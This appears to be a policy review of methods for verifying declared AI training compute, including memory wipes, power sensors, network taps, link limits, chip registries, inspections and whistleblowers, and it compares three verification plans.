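Memory wipes could make leftover chip time less useful to a developer who is cheating. A hidden run has to keep its half-trained model somewhere between sessions. The verifier fills all of a machine's memory with random numbers, then asks for some of them back to confirm that there is no room for anything else. samdorey reports early experiments on Nvidia H200s in *Memory Wipes* and gives about 24 hours for wiping a newer GB200 system, mostly because its disks are slow. Wiping only the faster memory would take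 an estimated 43 minutes. If done monthly, a full wipe would use 3.3% of the site's time and the shorter one 0.1%. But the shorter wipe leaves out the disks, where a developer would naturally store a half-trained model.

### Power, traffic and cables

Compute accounting is more convincing if some of the figures don't come from the operator. An electricity meter can show roughly whether a site was busy, and a sensor on each chip can reveal much more.

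*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tests a monitor that is trained only on the declared work and raises an alarm at anything else. Unlike workload classifiers, it needs no examples of forbidden work. In an experiment with one Nvidia H200 and a 168-million-parameter model, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

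One false alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but if that rate held, 20,000 chips would produce about 55,000 false alarms a day. A verifier would have to look for alarms on many chips at once, the pattern a large training run should produce.

A bigger weakness is that the monitor learns from recordings the verifier has to make on the operator's own chips. The study found that including 90 seconds of training in the roughly half an hour of recordings used to set the alarm level could make the monitor miss one kind of hidden training. The monitor still raised no false alarms and still recognised ordinary training when tested on it, so neither result exposed the fault. The verifier therefore needs to control exactly what the chips are doing while it records them.

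Network taps copy the data that passes between machines. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* would place them on the cables leaving each group of chips. The tap sends the verifier only hashes, and the operator keeps the data. The verifier can later demand a random part of the data and have its contents recomputed in a sealed room. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use taps to keep records, so the basic equipment exists. But taps suit inference better than training, because chips in a training run exchange far more data. The verifier also has to guard against the operator getting information past the tap by radio or through the power lines.

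A verifier could restrict the traffic instead of recording it. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting a group of 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only very slowly with the outside. Text takes up little space, so the group can still answer users. Training across several groups would require them to exchange updates about as large as the model. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, that is 200 gigabytes. At 10 megabytes per second, one exchange would take more than five hours.

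A single group of 128 H100s would need about six years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP on its own at 40% utilisation. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing technology would probably be enough to build such limits, and an inspector could check the limits without seeing any code. The main threat to these limits is training methods that exchange much less data. The limits suit only sites that promise to do no large-scale training, since they would make even honest large-scale training impossible.

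A Chinese government programme checks some declarations about computing power against physical evidence. According to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), data-centre operators report their capacity every quarter, officials inspect a random sample of at least a tenth of machine rooms, and provincial authorities check electricity and traffic meters. The programme measures how much computing power a region has, not how people use it, but it shows that a government can organise routine visits on a national scale.

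Shavit estimates that an international version would need about 232 inspectors to have a 90% chance of catching any run above about 10²⁵ FLOP within a month of its end. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. He assumes a world with 10 million AI chips, each three times as fast as an H100. His estimate also relies on the on-chip training records in his scheme, which today's chips don't keep.

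### Finding the sites that nobody declared

None of these methods works at a site the verifier doesn't know about. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would give governments the last few years of sales records from chip makers, server makers and distributors. Officials would compare the chips sold with the chips declared, then search for any that were missing.

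The draft treaty also relies on electricity use, because a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city. Its inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody had turned one into a data centre. Satellite images could help find large buildings and cooling equipment, but Baker and colleagues treat them as a supplement because they are less robust than the main methods.

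Power and satellite data are much less useful for smaller sites. At 700 watts each, 5,000 H100s draw 3.5 megawatts, excluding cooling, which wouldn't look unusual for a factory. At 40% utilisation, the chips could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 59 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres. A list that starts at the chip factory has a good chance of being complete for new chips.

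Chips that companies have already sold are a harder problem. Shavit points out that governments may be unable to find many of the older ones, so a hidden run small enough to fit on them could go undetected. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates chip registries as feasible in the near term and trade-data analysis as possible now. The smuggling cases show that officials can use customs data to estimate how many chips to look for, but not to find out where they went.

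### What employees can report

An employee may know about a hidden training run even if no instrument could detect it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use. They would keep the programmes narrow, with staff reporting certain violations privately to an authority instead of publishing company secrets.

If 50 people know about a hidden run and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. If only ten know, it falls to 18%. In reality their choices aren't independent, because a company planning to cheat would pick loyal staff and could tell most of the engineers that the run was legal. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective these programmes are, because that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

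Legal protection matters more when the report would damage a powerful employer, and most when the government is behind the violation. A law against dismissal is little help to someone whose government wants to keep the training run secret, so an international programme would need a way to protect people from their governments.

Someone else usually has to confirm a report, and the other methods make this much easier. If an engineer says that a hidden model ran on certain racks in March, the verifier can ask for the power readings for those racks and the matching data from the network tap. Inspectors could also interview other staff separately and compare their accounts. Interviews need little technology, but a well-prepared liar may deceive the interviewer.

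### How the methods compare

| Method | Claim it can support | Readiness | Main weakness | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial re-execution | A declared run used the declared data and method | Tested on models of up to 2 billion parameters | Small changes and reinforcement learning | The developer's records, fixed before the check |
| Compute accounting | No run above a certain size fits into the unexplained time | Simple with honest logs, unsolved with a dishonest operator | False utilisation figures | Complete site records |
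| Power sensors | The chips did only the declared kinds of work | Tested on one chip | Corrupted reference recordings | Access to the chips |
| Network taps | The traffic matches the declared jobs | Parts exist, but the full system doesn't | Large training runs and hidden signals | Equipment on the cables |
| Limits on links | These groups of chips didn't train a large model together | Probably needs only minor changes to existing equipment | Training methods that exchange little data | Control of the cables |
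| Site inspection | The declared chips are present | Ready now | A count doesn't show use | Entry to the building |
| Sales records | Few chips are missing from the declarations | Near-term | Resale, smuggling and older chips | Cooperation or legal orders to sellers |
| Satellite and energy data | No very large undeclared site exists in an area | Usable now as a supplement | Small or disguised sites | Images and electricity records |
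| Whistleblowers | A particular violation happened | Ready now | Loyal or uninformed staff | Legal protection and a safe channel |

### Three plans for combining them

Baker and colleagues divide verification into six layers: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors combined with partial re-execution, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. They think each layer, fully built, could verify compliance on its own, so the whole system needn't fail if one layer does. This seems optimistic for the last three layers, which depend on people and whose effectiveness they call unclear.

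Scher and Thiergart start with what governments want to know, such as where the chips are and whether a known site is doing a large training run. They argue that access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. For example, an inspector who can enter a building and watch the cables relies less on security features built into the chips.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* assumes the least trust. The operator, the verifier and a third party would each bring their own machines into a sealed room and repeat the same work. A result would leave the room only if all three agreed.

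The plans differ most on whether rivals should try to build chips that both can trust. Baker and colleagues want open, carefully vetted security designs that chip makers would adopt. Scher and Thiergart want early work on data centres that both sides trust and on guarantee processors, the separate security chips that would issue signed receipts. The 2026 draft would give such efforts very low priority, because a government can hide a flaw so deep in a chip that even an electron microscope may not reveal it. Comparing the outputs of three distrusted machines avoids the problem, but it requires buying three sets of hardware and making sure that they don't share a weakness.

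They also disagree about timing. Scher and Thiergart think many agreements could be verifiable very soon with enough political will, though most of the technical methods need years of research. They expect engineers could design and test one kind of guarantee processor for existing chips in under two years. Baker and colleagues think only the layers that rely on people are nearly ready, and expect cheats to get around the technical ones until research makes substantial progress. The 2026 draft requires a system that governments could install in weeks or months. No one has demonstrated one, and the draft lists missing parts, including a device to strip hidden signals from network traffic.

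The best starting point depends on who the verifier is. All three plans are designed to withstand rival governments, which is the hardest case. A regulator checking a company under its own laws can choose the equipment and punish tampering, so it doesn't need three sets of machines. Its best start is probably a list of chips and a small trusted cluster for repeating segments of the training run. According to the draft, total FLOP reveals too little about whether a developer is following the rules. That may be true for a treaty about how people use AI, but the EU's threshold is a total, so checking total FLOP would still be useful there.

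### Which checks need consent, and which need a law?

Partial re-execution depends on the developer's cooperation before training begins. A court can order the developer to hand over its files later, but it can't recover checkpoints that nobody saved or show that a file existed before the check. A legislature that wanted this evidence would have to require developers to file hashes during the run. The European Commission's powers to demand documents and appoint experts would be more useful if developers had already filed hashes.

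A cloud company could agree to power sensors or network taps without seeing its customer's code, although its contract or privacy law might prevent this. It couldn't offer partial re-execution on its own, because the developer holds the data and the training program. At a site that the developer owns, the developer can refuse everything unless a law or a condition of sale requires it to cooperate. Shavit would treat a refusal as a sign of guilt. That is fair only if the company had a clear duty to cooperate, since a company may also refuse in order to protect its customers.

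Governments can get other evidence without the operator's consent. They can order chip sellers and power companies to produce records, and anyone can buy satellite images. Whistleblowers can come forward without their employer's permission, but they need protection from it. These sources are the most likely to reveal an undeclared site, but they show little about the training that took place there.

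Shavit suggests that companies publish hashes of their training records now, before any law requires it, and help one another check them. This wouldn't prove that the companies hadn't trained other models, but it would give verifiers practice checking the training of models far larger than the 2-billion-parameter ones tested so far.
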